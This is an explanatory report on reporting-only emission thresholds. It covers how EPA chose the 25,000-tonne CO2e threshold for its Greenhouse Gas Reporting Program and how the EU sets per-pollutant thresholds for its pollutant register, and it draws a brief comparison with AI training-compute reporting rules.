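# Reporting-only emission thresholds and what they teach about compute reporting

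## What a reporting-only threshold is

A reporting-only threshold is a size above which an operator must report an activity to a regulator but need not limit it. One main example is the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run since 2010. Most types of industrial site must report under it once they emit 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) in a year. CO2e is a unit for adding up different greenhouse gases by their warming effect. EPA proposed in September 2025 to end most of the programme, but had not repealed the reporting rule as of mid-2026.

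If a food-processing plant's gas boilers emit 26,000 tonnes of CO2e in a year, its owner must send EPA a report by 31 March of the following year. For 2025 emissions, EPA moved the deadline to 30 October 2026. *What are the general monitoring, reporting, recordkeeping and verification requirements*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, lists what the report must contain. The report gives the plant's total emissions in CO2e, the tonnes of each gas, data on individual boilers, and the names of the US parent companies with the percentage each one owns. It also states how many hours of measurements were missing and had to be filled in. A representative of the owner signs a certification.

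EPA prescribes how to calculate emissions from each type of activity, and an owner who changes method during the year must explain why in writing. The plant needs a written monitoring plan that identifies, by job title, who collects the data and describes how staff maintain the instruments. It must keep its records for at least three years. An owner who discovers a substantive error in an old report must submit a corrected version within 45 days. EPA may also audit the plant.

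The GHGRP "does not impose emissions limits", according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2023). If the plant doubled its output and emitted 52,000 tonnes the next year, the rule would require the owner only to report the larger figure. It would not require the owner to buy an allowance, fit new equipment to the boilers or ask permission to expand, though other laws might.

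Leaving the programme is slower than entering it. Under the eCFR's *General Provision*, a site may stop reporting after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes, or after three below 15,000. A plant that fell from 26,000 tonnes to 24,000 would therefore keep reporting for five years, and one later year at 25,000 or more would bring it back in. This gives EPA continuous data on plants near the threshold and leaves owners little to gain from cutting emissions just enough to fall below it.

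### Limits and charges

Regulators also use size thresholds for duties heavier than reporting. In the European Union, a combustion plant with a thermal input of 50 megawatts or more needs a permit under the Industrial Emissions Directive, and the permit sets conditions on what the plant may release. In the United States, EPA has limited greenhouse gases from power plants through standards that are legally separate from the reporting rule. EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 power-plant standards on 14 September 2026 and proposed to repeal the rest, but that repeal did not change a power plant's duty to report its carbon dioxide.

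A threshold can also trigger a charge. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 set up a programme to cut methane from the oil and gas industry, which EPA describes in *Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W*. Subpart W is the part of the GHGRP rule that covers petroleum and natural gas systems. Facilities that reported more than 25,000 tonnes of CO2e under subpart W, the same threshold as in the reporting rule, became subject to a charge on methane above a level set by law. No bills went out, because Congress disapproved EPA's implementing rule in March 2025, as EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* records. A later statute postponed the charge to emissions in 2034.

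How an operator behaves near a threshold depends on what happens above it. If emissions there are charged or limited, each extra tonne reported may cost money or be a violation. Under a reporting-only rule, the direct cost is the work of measuring and filing. EPA's *Proposed Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2009) put that cost at about four cents per tonne on average. At that rate the food plant would pay roughly $1,000 a year, and probably somewhat more, since much of the work is the same whatever the size of the site.

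So the owner has less reason to understate emissions, but still has some, because reports become public and companies care about their reputations. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, quotes an energy analyst who told a private trade meeting in 2023 that stricter methane reporting would be a "major PR headache" for oil and gas firms.

### What counts toward 25,000 tonnes

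To compare itself with the threshold, a site multiplies the tonnes of each gas it emits by that gas's warming factor and adds the results:

CO2e = (tonnes of gas 1 × factor 1) + (tonnes of gas 2 × factor 2) + …

The factor, called the global warming potential, is the warming that a tonne of the gas causes over 100 years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. CustomsMobile's *Table A-1 to Subpart A of Part 98* reproduces the rule's current values, which are 1 for carbon dioxide, 28 for methane, 265 for nitrous oxide and 23,500 for sulphur hexafluoride, a gas used to insulate electrical equipment. Just over one tonne of sulphur hexafluoride is therefore enough to reach the threshold.

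Suppose a gas compressor station emits 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 850 tonnes of methane. The methane counts as 850 × 28 = 23,800 tonnes of CO2e, which brings the total to 25,800, so the station must report. Under the previous methane factor of 25, the same emissions came to 23,250 tonnes and the station was exempt. EPA changed the factor in 2024 to reflect newer science. *Revisions of Global Warming Potential Values for the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2024) required sites that the change put above the threshold to begin complying on 1 January 2025. Sites that fell below the threshold under the new factors could eventually stop reporting. When a threshold is set in a composite unit, a change in the conversion factors can therefore change which sites must report, even if the number in the rule stays the same.

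The sum also depends on what the rule includes. Carbon dioxide from burning wood and other biomass does not count toward the threshold, but methane and nitrous oxide from the same combustion do. Carbon dioxide that a site captures and sends elsewhere also counts. The rule excludes research and development from every type of activity it defines.

Those types of activity, such as cement making or petroleum and natural gas systems, are called source categories. The Congressional Research Service counted 46 in 2023, most with their own part of the rule and calculation method. Power generation, cement, aluminium and ammonia plants are among those that must report however much they emit. In many other categories, a site must report only if its emissions reach 25,000 tonnes.

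A site like the food plant, which has boilers but belongs to no listed industry, must report if its combustion emissions reach 25,000 tonnes and its equipment can burn at least 30 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour. Because of the capacity test, small sites don't have to calculate their emissions. According to EPA (2025), burning anthracite, a carbon-heavy coal, emits 103.69 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu. Boilers of exactly that capacity, burning anthracite at full load all year, would emit about 27,000 tonnes, so a smaller site has little chance of reaching the threshold.

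### Emitters, suppliers and coverage

The food plant is a direct emitter, which means it reports the gases released on its own site. The GHGRP also collects reports from suppliers, companies that report the emissions their fuel or gas will cause when customers use it. A refinery can be both, reporting the carbon dioxide from its own furnaces and, separately, the carbon dioxide drivers will emit when they burn its petrol. The refinery's report lets EPA account for emissions from millions of cars without requiring their owners to report.

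Requiring suppliers to report greatly increases coverage, the share of all emissions that appears in the reports. According to EPA's *Learn About the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP)*, an explanation archived in January 2021, about 7,600 facilities reported direct emissions that made up roughly half of the US total. Reports from about 1,000 suppliers raised coverage to between 85 and 90 percent. Even a well-chosen threshold on direct emissions alone would have missed the other half. However, the two sets of reports overlap. Gas that a factory burns may be in both the factory's report and its supplier's, so adding the reports together doesn't give a national total.

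That total comes from the national inventory, a country's estimate of all its emissions, including those from farms, homes and small businesses that never file a report. The inventory total is the denominator when coverage is calculated. Facility reports and the inventory are not fully independent, because EPA has used the reports to help prepare the US inventory, which it submits to the United Nations. By April 2026 EPA had failed to release the inventory two years in a row, according to Lyon (2026), in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*, and a university centre had produced one instead.

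### Where the two programmes came from

The GHGRP began with the appropriations act for fiscal 2008, in which Congress gave EPA $3.5 million to write a rule requiring companies to report greenhouse gases "above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy". Congress did not say what an appropriate threshold was. Under an accompanying statement, EPA was to use its existing powers under the Clean Air Act, which include broad authority to demand information. EPA proposed a rule in March 2009 and the final version took effect that December. Companies began collecting data for 2010 and filed their first reports in 2011.

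European registers instead grew out of the Aarhus Convention, a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe agreement that gives the public rights to get environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Its Kyiv Protocol commits countries to keeping public registers of the pollution that industrial sites release or send away as waste. The EU did this through the European Pollutant Release and Transfer Register (E-PRTR), which covers many pollutants besides greenhouse gases. The European Commission's *Industrial Emissions Portal Regulation (IEPR)* describes the successor law, in force since May 2024, which adds data on sites' use of energy, water and raw materials. The first data under the new law will cover 2027 and appear in 2028.

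Both programmes publish their data, and American and European officials use it. But the American rule was meant to give policymakers information they lacked, while the European register was meant to give citizens information they had a right to. Many sites in the European register also hold permits that limit their pollution. By contrast, most American industries in 2010 had to report their greenhouse gases before they faced any federal limit on them.

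### Why collect data before making rules

EPA's 2009 fact sheet said the purpose of reporting was to gather data "to inform future policy decisions". A regulator at that stage does not know who all the emitters are, how much each one emits or what a limit would cost.

A reporting threshold makes emitters responsible for identifying themselves. Operators know what fuel they burn, and the GHGRP rule requires them to check again whether they qualify whenever they expand, change fuel or run longer hours. EPA's early estimate shows why this helps. When EPA proposed the rule in 2009, it expected about 13,000 facilities to report, but by 2021 it was receiving reports from 7,608 direct emitters and 966 suppliers. Some of the gap may reflect later changes to the rule, and some industries shrank or switched fuels in the meantime, so it is not a clean measure of error. Still, an agency that planned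 limits around the 2009 estimate would have planned for thousands more sites than later reported.

Emission quantities are harder to learn than the names of emitters. Before a common reporting rule, a company that published its emissions could choose its own method and leave out awkward sources, so comparisons between two cement works were unreliable. Prescribed methods make the numbers comparable, at least in principle. The numbers also show how emissions are spread within an industry, which affects the cost of limiting them. A limit aimed at a few old plants may be cheap for everyone else if those plants emit most of the industry's total, but the same reduction involves far more sites if emissions are spread evenly. EPA has used GHGRP data in evaluating emission standards for new industrial sources, among other policies. A single survey could have supplied a list of emitters and a first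 estimate, but yearly reports are needed to see whether emissions are already falling without a limit.

The case for waiting to set limits is weaker where the regulator already has good information. Power plants were reporting carbon dioxide to EPA before the GHGRP existed, and Congress told the agency it could reuse those requirements. Another few years of reports would have added much less for that industry than they did for landfills or gas pipelines. Collecting data also only postpones the decision about limits, so a regulator may end up with excellent emissions records that nobody has acted on.

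Governments have since begun to apply reporting-only thresholds to artificial intelligence. These rules require developers to notify an authority when a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (written FLOP), passes a set figure. Here too, governments are unsure who the large operators are and what a limit would cost, but they have no national inventory of training compute, so they cannot measure what share of the total the reports cover.

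## How EPA chose 25,000 tonnes

Congress let EPA choose the threshold. EPA (2009) proposed 25,000 tonnes in April 2009, after also considering 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The agency received about 16,800 written comments on the proposal, some asking for a higher or lower threshold. *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (EPA, 2009), the final rule issued that October, kept the threshold at 25,000 tonnes.

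US agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of a major rule. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) compared the four thresholds. EPA did not put a dollar value on the benefits of better data, so the comparison can show which threshold makes data cheaper to collect, but not how much data is worth paying for.

### The four thresholds compared

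| Threshold (tonnes CO2e a year) | Reporters | Emissions reported (million tonnes CO2e) | Share of US emissions | Cost in first year ($ million) | Cost in each later year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54,229 | 3,926 | 56% | 397.6 | 285.8 |
| 10,000 | 16,718 | 3,861 | 55% | 160.1 | 119.9 |
| 25,000 | 10,152 | 3,827 | 54% | 132.0 | 89.1 |
| 100,000 | 6,269 | 3,738 | 53% | 88.2 | 68.7 |

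Costs are in 2006 dollars and include $17 million a year for EPA's own work. The count of reporters includes fuel suppliers, but the emissions figures exclude the fuel they supply because EPA did not know how much of it other reporters would burn. EPA expected the final rule to cover about 85 percent of US emissions with that fuel included. The count of 10,152 reporters is lower than the proposal's 13,000 partly because EPA deferred eleven source categories for further study, including underground coal mines and oil and gas systems.

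Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 tonnes removes almost nine in ten reporters, but the lost emissions come to less than 3 percent of the US total. The loss is small in large part because all 1,108 reporters in the power industry report at any of the four thresholds, and they account for 2,262 million tonnes, well over half of the emissions in the table.

Subtracting one row from the next shows what each reduction in the threshold adds.

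| Change in threshold | Extra reporters | Extra emissions (million tonnes) | Extra tonnes per extra reporter | First-year cost per extra tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 25,000 | 3,883 | 89 | 22,900 | $0.49 |
| 25,000 to 10,000 | 6,566 | 34 | 5,200 | $0.83 |
| 10,000 to 1,000 | 37,511 | 65 | 1,700 | $3.65 |

The emissions each extra reporter adds fall most sharply when the threshold drops below 25,000 tonnes, to less than a quarter of the amount in the step before. The cost per extra tonne rises most in the last step, below 10,000 tonnes. EPA puts that cost at $2.70, which is too low because the agency calculated it against the 25,000-tonne threshold instead of the 10,000-tonne one.

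Some of these estimates cannot be right. A site that joins when the threshold falls from 25,000 to 10,000 tonnes must emit at least 10,000, so the new sites cannot average 5,200. Most of the discrepancy comes from general combustion, the category for boilers, heaters and engines at sites of all kinds. EPA estimated that this category would add 5,000 sites but only 10 million tonnes, or 2,000 tonnes per site. Unless the two columns measure different things, EPA either overestimated the sites or underestimated the tonnes. Correcting either error would strengthen the case for the 10,000-tonne threshold. If the number of sites is right, they would add at least 50 million tonnes, and the overall cost of lowering the threshold would fall below 40 cents per extra tonne. Even then, the lower threshold would add only about 1 percent of US emissions while increasing the number of reporters by 65 percent.

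### The case against the other numbers

EPA rejected a 1,000-tonne threshold because it would have shifted the programme's focus from large emitters to small ones. Tens of thousands of small businesses would have had to report, though together they accounted for less than 10 percent of national emissions. The Clean Air Act's permit programmes have even lower thresholds, at 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. EPA roughly estimated that 350,000 facilities, including large office buildings and hotels, emitted more than 100 tons of greenhouse gases, and it decided against any similar threshold for reporting.

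A 10,000-tonne threshold had more support. Some commenters wanted it because they expected future limits on emissions to begin at 25,000 tonnes, and worried that companies would respond by shifting production to smaller sites. If reporting also began at 25,000 tonnes, the regulator would have no data on those smaller sites. EPA replied that a 10,000-tonne threshold would roughly double the number of reporters and add one percent to national coverage, but its own analysis put the increase in reporters at 65 percent. EPA's reply did not address the possible shift to smaller sites.

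Commenters who preferred a threshold of 100,000 tonnes said it would cover an appropriate share of emissions with less work for industry. They had a good case on the totals, since by EPA's figures moving from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes would cut the number of reporters by 38 percent and reported emissions by only 2 percent. EPA objected that the higher threshold would give an incomplete picture of several industries. Its examples in the proposal included lime, where 52 of 89 plants would report, and nitric acid, where about 40 of 45 would. But those lime plants emit 94 percent of their industry's total, and those nitric acid plants emit 99 percent of theirs. Glass, lead and landfills are better examples. At 100,000 tonnes, only one glass plant in the country and no lead producers would have reported, and coverage of landfill emissions would have fallen from 82 to 59 percent.

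Several commenters asked EPA to analyse a threshold of 50,000 tonnes. EPA answered that no threshold between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes would substantially reduce the number of reporters compared with the options it had already studied, and that most sites emitted either much more or much less than 25,000 tonnes. The published estimates do not clearly support this. They show 2,000 general combustion sites between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes with combined emissions of 50 million tonnes, an average of 25,000 each. If that is correct, nearly all of these sites were just above the threshold, and a 50,000-tonne threshold would have exempted them. However, EPA rounded the figures too heavily to show whether it was right.

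The agency also wanted its data to fit with other programmes. California already used 25,000 tonnes, and most other state programmes used that figure or a lower one. Many of the companies EPA met before proposing the rule supported the 25,000-tonne threshold, as did most of the public commenters.

EPA accepted that a different threshold might suit a few industries better, but it wanted a single number. A uniform threshold treats industries alike and makes the rule easier to apply at sites with several activities. It also helps the agency study policies that would use a single threshold.

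The 25,000-tonne threshold missed about half of the glass industry's emissions. It required 55 of the 374 glass plants to report, whereas a 10,000-tonne threshold would have covered 158 plants and 91 percent of emissions. By EPA's estimates, the additional glass data would have cost roughly 50 cents a tonne in the first year, about the same as the agency accepted across the economy when it chose 25,000 tonnes over 100,000. By that standard, a lower threshold for glass alone would have been reasonable value.

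### Capacity, all-in industries and sites

EPA would have preferred to base thresholds on capacity, such as the tonnes of product a plant can make in a year. Operators could then tell whether the rule applied to them without estimating their emissions. But in most industries the agency lacked the data to determine which capacity corresponded to 25,000 tonnes of emissions, and in some industries emissions depend more on a plant's design and operation than on its capacity.

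EPA based the threshold on a site's actual emissions in a calendar year. Some Clean Air Act rules also count potential emissions, which are what a site would release if it ran continuously. EPA explained that under that approach, a factory working one shift a day would have to calculate its emissions as though it worked three. It would also have to assume it used the fuels and materials that produce the most greenhouse gas, unless an enforceable limit prevented their use. Many small emitters would have crossed the threshold even though their actual emissions were below it.

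The drawback of using actual emissions is that they vary with the market, so an operator may not know until late in the year whether a site has reached 25,000 tonnes. The monitoring requirements still generally apply from 1 January, so EPA advised sites near the threshold to consider monitoring from the start of the year.

Landfills are an exception. Their threshold applies to all the methane they generate, including any they capture and burn, so that landfills of similar size and management all report whether or not they have a gas recovery system. Counting captured methane is also one reason the additional facilities that report under a 25,000-tonne threshold, compared with a 100,000-tonne one, average slightly less than 25,000 tonnes of actual emissions each.

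EPA requires every plant in some source categories to report, and it calls these categories "all-in". The proposal had 19 of them. The final list is shorter and includes oil refineries and plants that make cement, lime, nitric acid, soda ash or titanium dioxide. EPA listed an industry if all of its plants emitted more than 25,000 tonnes, or if only a few fell slightly short. EPA estimated that the all-in rule added no reporters, because every existing plant in these industries would have reached 25,000 tonnes anyway. The rule saved operators the work of checking whether they met the threshold, and several companies and other groups had asked for whole industries to be included for that reason.

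One entry on the all-in list does have a size threshold. Certain plants that destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, must report if they destroy more than 2.14 tonnes of it a year. At the time, EPA counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the threshold equalled almost exactly 25,000 tonnes of CO2e.

Makers of glass, lead, zinc, hydrogen, ferroalloys, paper, and iron and steel report only if they reach 25,000 tonnes. They must add emissions from their industrial processes to those from burning fuel, because a site may have many small units whose combined emissions are large. To limit the work, EPA left out minor sources for which the rule has no calculation method, such as methane from coal piles.

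The threshold applies to each site rather than to the company that owns it. A site includes adjoining properties under common ownership or control, even if a public road runs between them. A company with ten separate factories that each emit 20,000 tonnes may not have to report, even though its emissions total 200,000 tonnes.

Some commenters objected to site-by-site reporting and wanted companies to report their total emissions. They argued that the location of a greenhouse gas source makes no difference to the climate and that a company's overall footprint is important. EPA replied that it needed data on individual sites to study possible emission standards, which apply to plants and equipment. Ownership also changes often, and the people who best understand a plant's emissions usually work there. Importers of fuel and industrial gases report as companies because they may have no plant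 to assign the emissions to.

Other commenters complained that fuel suppliers and the sites that burn the fuel would report overlapping emissions. EPA had considered a system without this overlap. It would have had about 32 percent fewer reporters and cost companies about 26 percent less, with nearly the same coverage. The agency kept both sets of reports because it might later regulate either group. A low-carbon fuel standard, for example, applies to suppliers, while an emission standard applies to the sites that burn the fuel.

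### The entry test for a gas boiler

For the food-processing plant described earlier, only emissions from fuel-burning equipment count, excluding portable equipment and emergency generators. EPA had proposed a separate food-processing category but left it out of the final rule.

Burning natural gas releases about 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu of heat. The methane and nitrous oxide from the same flame add very little, so the amount of gas that takes a site to the threshold is:

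25,000,000 kg ÷ 53.06 kg per million Btu ≈ 471,000 million Btu a year

471,000 million Btu ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 54 million Btu an hour

A site that burns gas continuously at 54 million Btu an hour for a year will just reach 25,000 tonnes. A site with a capacity of 100 million Btu an hour reaches that total if it averages 54 percent of capacity over the year. The food plant, which emits 26,000 tonnes, burns about 490,000 million Btu a year.

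Sites below the capacity limit of 30 million Btu an hour can skip this calculation. If such a site burned only gas and never stopped, its emissions would be at most:

30 × 8,760 × 53.06 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 13,900 tonnes

This is little more than half the threshold. EPA set the exemption below 54 million Btu because it had to cover other fuels, and coal releases much more carbon dioxide than gas for the same heat. According to EPA, a site below the limit would stay under 25,000 tonnes with any fossil fuel, even if it ran all year. That is true of gas and fuel oil, but on the figures given earlier, a site just below the limit that burned anthracite all year could emit slightly more than 25,000 tonnes and still be exempt.

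The single cut-off is less convenient for gas users. A site with gas boilers totalling 30 to 54 million Btu an hour cannot reach 25,000 tonnes by burning gas, but it is too large for the exemption and still has to do the calculation. EPA asked whether it should set different capacity limits for different types of site, but kept one figure for all. It expected about 30,000 sites to have to work out whether they had to report, and about 17,000 of those to find that they did not. EPA had no list of these sites, so it estimated their number from a 2005 study of boilers, assuming three boilers per factory and one per commercial site.

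### Leaving the programme

Under the proposed rule, most sites that had reported once would have had to keep reporting even if their emissions fell, a principle known as "once in, always in". EPA wanted to follow the same group of sites over time, since a changing group makes trends hard to read. It recognised that the principle might discourage sites from cutting emissions, and noted that California let a site apply to stop reporting after three years below the threshold.

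Many industrial companies objected to the proposal on the same ground. Other commenters supported it because they wanted a consistent long-term record. EPA compromised by letting facilities stop reporting after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes or three below 15,000, and both provisions are still in the rule.

Suppose a plant emits 26,000 tonnes in one year, then 24,000, 25,500 and 24,500. Under the five-year rule, it reports throughout. If one low year were enough to leave, it would drop out after the second year, return for the third and drop out again after the fourth. The industry's reported emissions would jump up and down by about 25,000 tonnes even though the plant's real emissions had barely changed.

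The 15,000-tonne exit is for sites that have made large cuts. Their emissions would have to rise by more than two-thirds to reach the threshold again, and EPA thought ordinary variation was unlikely to cause such a rise. The shorter wait also gives owners a reason to make deep cuts. Owners using either exit must tell EPA why emissions fell, so the agency can learn which reductions might work at other sites.

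A site enters the programme after one year at 25,000 tonnes but needs at least three years to leave, so some of the sites reporting in any year are below the threshold. Sites can also leave in industries where every plant must report regardless of its emissions. A small lime plant, for example, has to report from its first year but can stop after five years below 25,000 tonnes.

Owners can also stop reporting when they close every process that the rule covers, but they must first file a report for the year of closure. Shutting down for a season or closing only part of a site does not count. If owners restart any of the closed processes, they must report again, even if emissions are below 25,000 tonnes.

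### The predicted cost of reporting

EPA predicted that reporting would cost $132 million in the first year, with companies paying $115 million and the government $17 million. Companies' costs would drop to $72 million a year after that, because they would already have set up their monitoring. The combined cost to companies and government would average about three cents per tonne reported in the first year and two cents afterwards.

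The average is a poor guide to what a typical site would pay. Power plants produced most of the reported emissions, but EPA expected the rule to cost them only about $3,000 each per year because they already measured their carbon dioxide under another programme. A general combustion site such as the food plant would pay about $8,600 in the first year and $7,200 in later years. At 26,000 tonnes, the later figure is roughly 28 cents a tonne. The four-cent average in EPA's original proposal would suggest a cost of only about $1,000. A cement works would pay about $63,000 in the first year and $39,000 a year afterwards.

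The first-year total includes $17.2 million for sites that would check whether they had to report and find that they did not. EPA assumed these sites would spend nothing on checking in later years, which is probably too low because the rule requires them to check again when they expand or change fuel. EPA also assumed that a given type of site would cost the same at every threshold. If small sites are simpler and cheaper to monitor, the analysis overstates the cost of the lower thresholds.

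How companies measured their emissions could affect the cost even more than the threshold could. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 tonnes would have tripled the first-year cost. Requiring continuous monitors at every source would have raised it almost eightfold, to about $1.03 billion. EPA estimated that a much simpler method, multiplying the fuel burned by standard factors, would have reduced it to $73 million.

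The simpler method, using standard factors, was also much less accurate. Engineers working for EPA estimated its average uncertainty at 19.7 percent, compared with 7 percent for continuous monitors. EPA chose a mix of methods with an estimated uncertainty of 9.4 percent. Sites already required to use continuous monitors under other rules would also use them for greenhouse gases, and the rest would calculate emissions from measurements of their own fuel and materials.

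## How Europe sets a threshold for each pollutant

EPA could use a single threshold because greenhouse gases all warm the climate, so their effects can be added together. The European register also covers mercury, sulphur oxides, pesticides and dozens of other substances, and there is no sensible way to add a kilogram of mercury to a tonne of carbon dioxide. EU law therefore gives each pollutant its own threshold.

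The E-PRTR still governs reports on releases in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1244* (2024) replaces it for releases in 2027 and keeps the same basic test.

### The two-part test

An operator must report if its site meets two conditions:

1. It carries out a listed activity on a scale that reaches the capacity threshold for that activity.
2. During the year it releases at least one listed pollutant in a quantity above that pollutant's threshold, or sends away more than 2 tonnes of hazardous waste or 2,000 tonnes of other waste.

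A plant's capacity is how much it can do, regardless of how much it does in a given year. For most manufacturing, the regulation uses the capacity thresholds in the EU's permit law, the Industrial Emissions Directive. It sets its own for a few other activities. A sewage works meets the threshold if it can serve the equivalent of 100,000 people, and a fish farm that uses feed meets it if it can produce more than 500 tonnes a year. Underground mines and oil and gas wells have no capacity threshold, so all of them meet the first condition.

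EPA lacked the data to base its threshold on capacity. Europe can use less precise data because it uses capacity only to screen out small sites. A larger site's actual releases then determine whether it reports.

The new regulation lists 94 pollutants, with separate thresholds for releases to air, water and land. These are five of the thresholds for air, all unchanged from the E-PRTR:

| Pollutant | Threshold (kg a year) | Threshold (tonnes a year) |
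|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Methane | 100,000 | 100 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 100,000 | 100 |
| Sulphur oxides | 150,000 | 150 |
| Mercury | 10 | 0.01 |

Dioxins and furans, toxic by-products of burning, have the lowest threshold for air, at a tenth of a gram a year, which is one-trillionth of the threshold for carbon dioxide. Thresholds can also depend on where the pollutant goes. A site must report its mercury releases if they exceed 10 kilograms a year to air, or 1 kilogram a year to water or land.

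A site that meets both conditions reports amounts only for the pollutants that exceed their thresholds. Under the GHGRP, by contrast, a site above 25,000 tonnes reports its emissions of each greenhouse gas from the activities the rule covers, including gases it emits in small amounts.

### One plant in the register

Suppose a coal-fired plant that heats part of a city has a thermal input of 60 megawatts. This is above the directive's 50-megawatt threshold for combustion plants, so the plant meets the first condition. If it burns anthracite and runs at an average of 45 percent of full load, it emits about 84,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The other amounts below are invented but plausible for such a plant.

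| Release or waste | Amount in the year | Threshold | Amount in the register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide to air | 84,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | No |
| Methane to air | 1 tonne | 100 tonnes | No |
| Nitrogen oxides to air | 130 tonnes | 100 tonnes | Yes |
| Sulphur oxides to air | 140 tonnes | 150 tonnes | No |
| Mercury to air | 2 kg | 10 kg | No |
| Non-hazardous ash sent off-site | 3,000 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes | Yes |

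A resident who looked up the plant would find its nitrogen oxides and its ash, but not its carbon dioxide. In the United States, the same plant's carbon dioxide emissions would be more than three times the GHGRP threshold.

Now suppose a cold winter raises the plant's average load to 55 percent and its emissions rise in proportion. It emits about 102,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 171 tonnes of sulphur oxides, and both now appear in the register. The plant's emissions have risen by 22 percent, but its registered carbon dioxide has gone from zero to 102,000 tonnes. Anyone comparing the register's totals from year to year has to allow for jumps like this.

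The new regulation requires an operator that files a report to declare which releases are below their thresholds, so that users can distinguish a small release from missing data. National governments may require this declaration only in a site's first report, or in the first report after a release falls below its threshold.

The regulation has no equivalent of the American rule that keeps a site reporting until it has spent five years below the threshold. If the heating plant emitted 95 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and sent away 1,900 tonnes of ash in a mild year, its operator would not have to report at all. A site that stays close to its thresholds can therefore have gaps in its record, which EPA designed its exit rules to avoid.

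### Limits from other laws

The register does not restrict what the heating plant releases, but other laws do. The plant needs a permit under the Industrial Emissions Directive that limits pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. Its carbon dioxide is missing from the register, but the plant would normally fall under the EU's emissions trading system, which requires large combustion sites to report their carbon dioxide to the authorities and pay for it by surrendering an allowance for each tonne.

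Many sites in the register are in a similar position. The European Commission describes the register's reporting requirements as aligned with permit conditions, and the Portal publishes information about permitted sites alongside their releases. Operators must also state which of several EU environmental laws apply to them.

Farms are another example. In October 2026 the Commission adopted common operating rules under the emissions directive to reduce ammonia, nitrogen and phosphorus from large pig and poultry farms (*EU cracks down on farm emissions, targeting major livestock producers by 2032*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The rules cover about 30 percent of the EU's pig and poultry farms and will apply between 2030 and 2032, depending on the size of the farm.

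The register is therefore reporting-only, but most sites in it are also subject to other regulation. This makes it hard to tell what reporting achieves by itself, because a fall in a plant's nitrogen oxide emissions may be due to a tighter permit.

### From EPER to the Portal

The European Commission set up Europe's first register, the European Pollutant Emission Register (EPER), by a decision in July 2000. The register covered 50 pollutants released to air and water, and governments reported for only two years, 2001 and 2004. Its thresholds were reportedly meant to capture about 90 percent of industrial emissions.

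Regulation 166/2006 replaced EPER with the E-PRTR to carry out the Kyiv Protocol. Reporting became annual from 2007. The E-PRTR raised the number of pollutants to 91 and added waste sent off-site and releases to land. It also provided for estimates of pollution from diffuse sources, such as traffic, that are too small and scattered to report individually.

The 2024 regulation allows the Commission to set thresholds so that reports capture at least 90 percent of each pollutant's releases from the listed activities. For especially hazardous substances, the Commission may set the threshold at zero.

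To see how a regulator could turn such a goal into a threshold, suppose ten sites release a pollutant in these amounts, in tonnes a year:

500, 200, 100, 60, 50, 40, 20, 15, 10, 5

The total is 1,000 tonnes. The four largest sites release 860 tonnes, which is not enough, but the fifth brings the sum to 910. A threshold of 45 tonnes would therefore capture 91 percent of releases while exempting half the sites.

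The right threshold changes when emissions do, because a fixed threshold can miss a growing share of the remaining emissions as the biggest polluters get cleaner. If the largest site cut its releases from 500 tonnes to 100, the total would fall to 600 tonnes, of which the same five sites would release 510. Coverage would drop to 85 percent. To get back above 90 percent, the regulator would have to lower the threshold enough to include the site that releases 40 tonnes.

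EPA weighed the cost of extra reporters against the additional emissions their reports would cover, without setting a coverage target. A 90 percent coverage target is easier to explain and gives the Commission a reason to update old thresholds, but it doesn't account for cost. For some pollutants, the last few percent may come from thousands of small sites.

The two approaches also measure coverage against different totals. EPA compared its reports with all US emissions, while the European goal refers only to releases from the listed activities. A register could capture 90 percent of industrial nitrogen oxides and still miss most of a country's total if traffic were the main source. Measuring actual coverage in Europe requires separate estimates of the releases that fall below the thresholds.

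### What the 2017 evaluation found

In December 2017, the Commission published its evaluation of the E-PRTR. It recommended simplifying the reporting duties by linking them more closely with those under other pollution laws, especially the Industrial Emissions Directive and the law on urban waste water. It also called for more information about the context of releases, to make the data more useful.

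If the heating plant's nitrogen oxide emissions fell from 130 tonnes to 104, the plant might have installed better burners or run for fewer hours, and the total alone would not show which. Dividing emissions by the heat produced would separate the two explanations and allow a fairer comparison with other plants.

The Commission began acting on the first recommendation before the law changed. In June 2021, it developed the Industrial Emissions Portal, which combines the register's data with data on sites covered by the directive. The European Environment Agency, the EU body that runs the technical side of the register, supported the work.

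### What the 2024 regulation changes

The regulation requires operators to report production volume and operating hours. Rules from 2022 already covered production volume under the E-PRTR. Operators must also report each site's use of energy, water and the most relevant raw materials. The regulation sets no separate threshold for resource use, so a site that has to report because of one pollutant must report its resource use too.

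Operators will also report by installation instead of by facility, which the European Environment Agency lists among the main changes. A facility, the reporting unit under the E-PRTR, is everything one operator runs on one site. An installation is a technical unit, such as a power plant or a chemical production line, together with the equipment connected to it. Permits under the emissions directive apply to installations, so users will be able to compare an installation's releases with what its permit allows. Installations can be difficult to tell apart, and the law required the Commission to publish guidance with examples or drawings.

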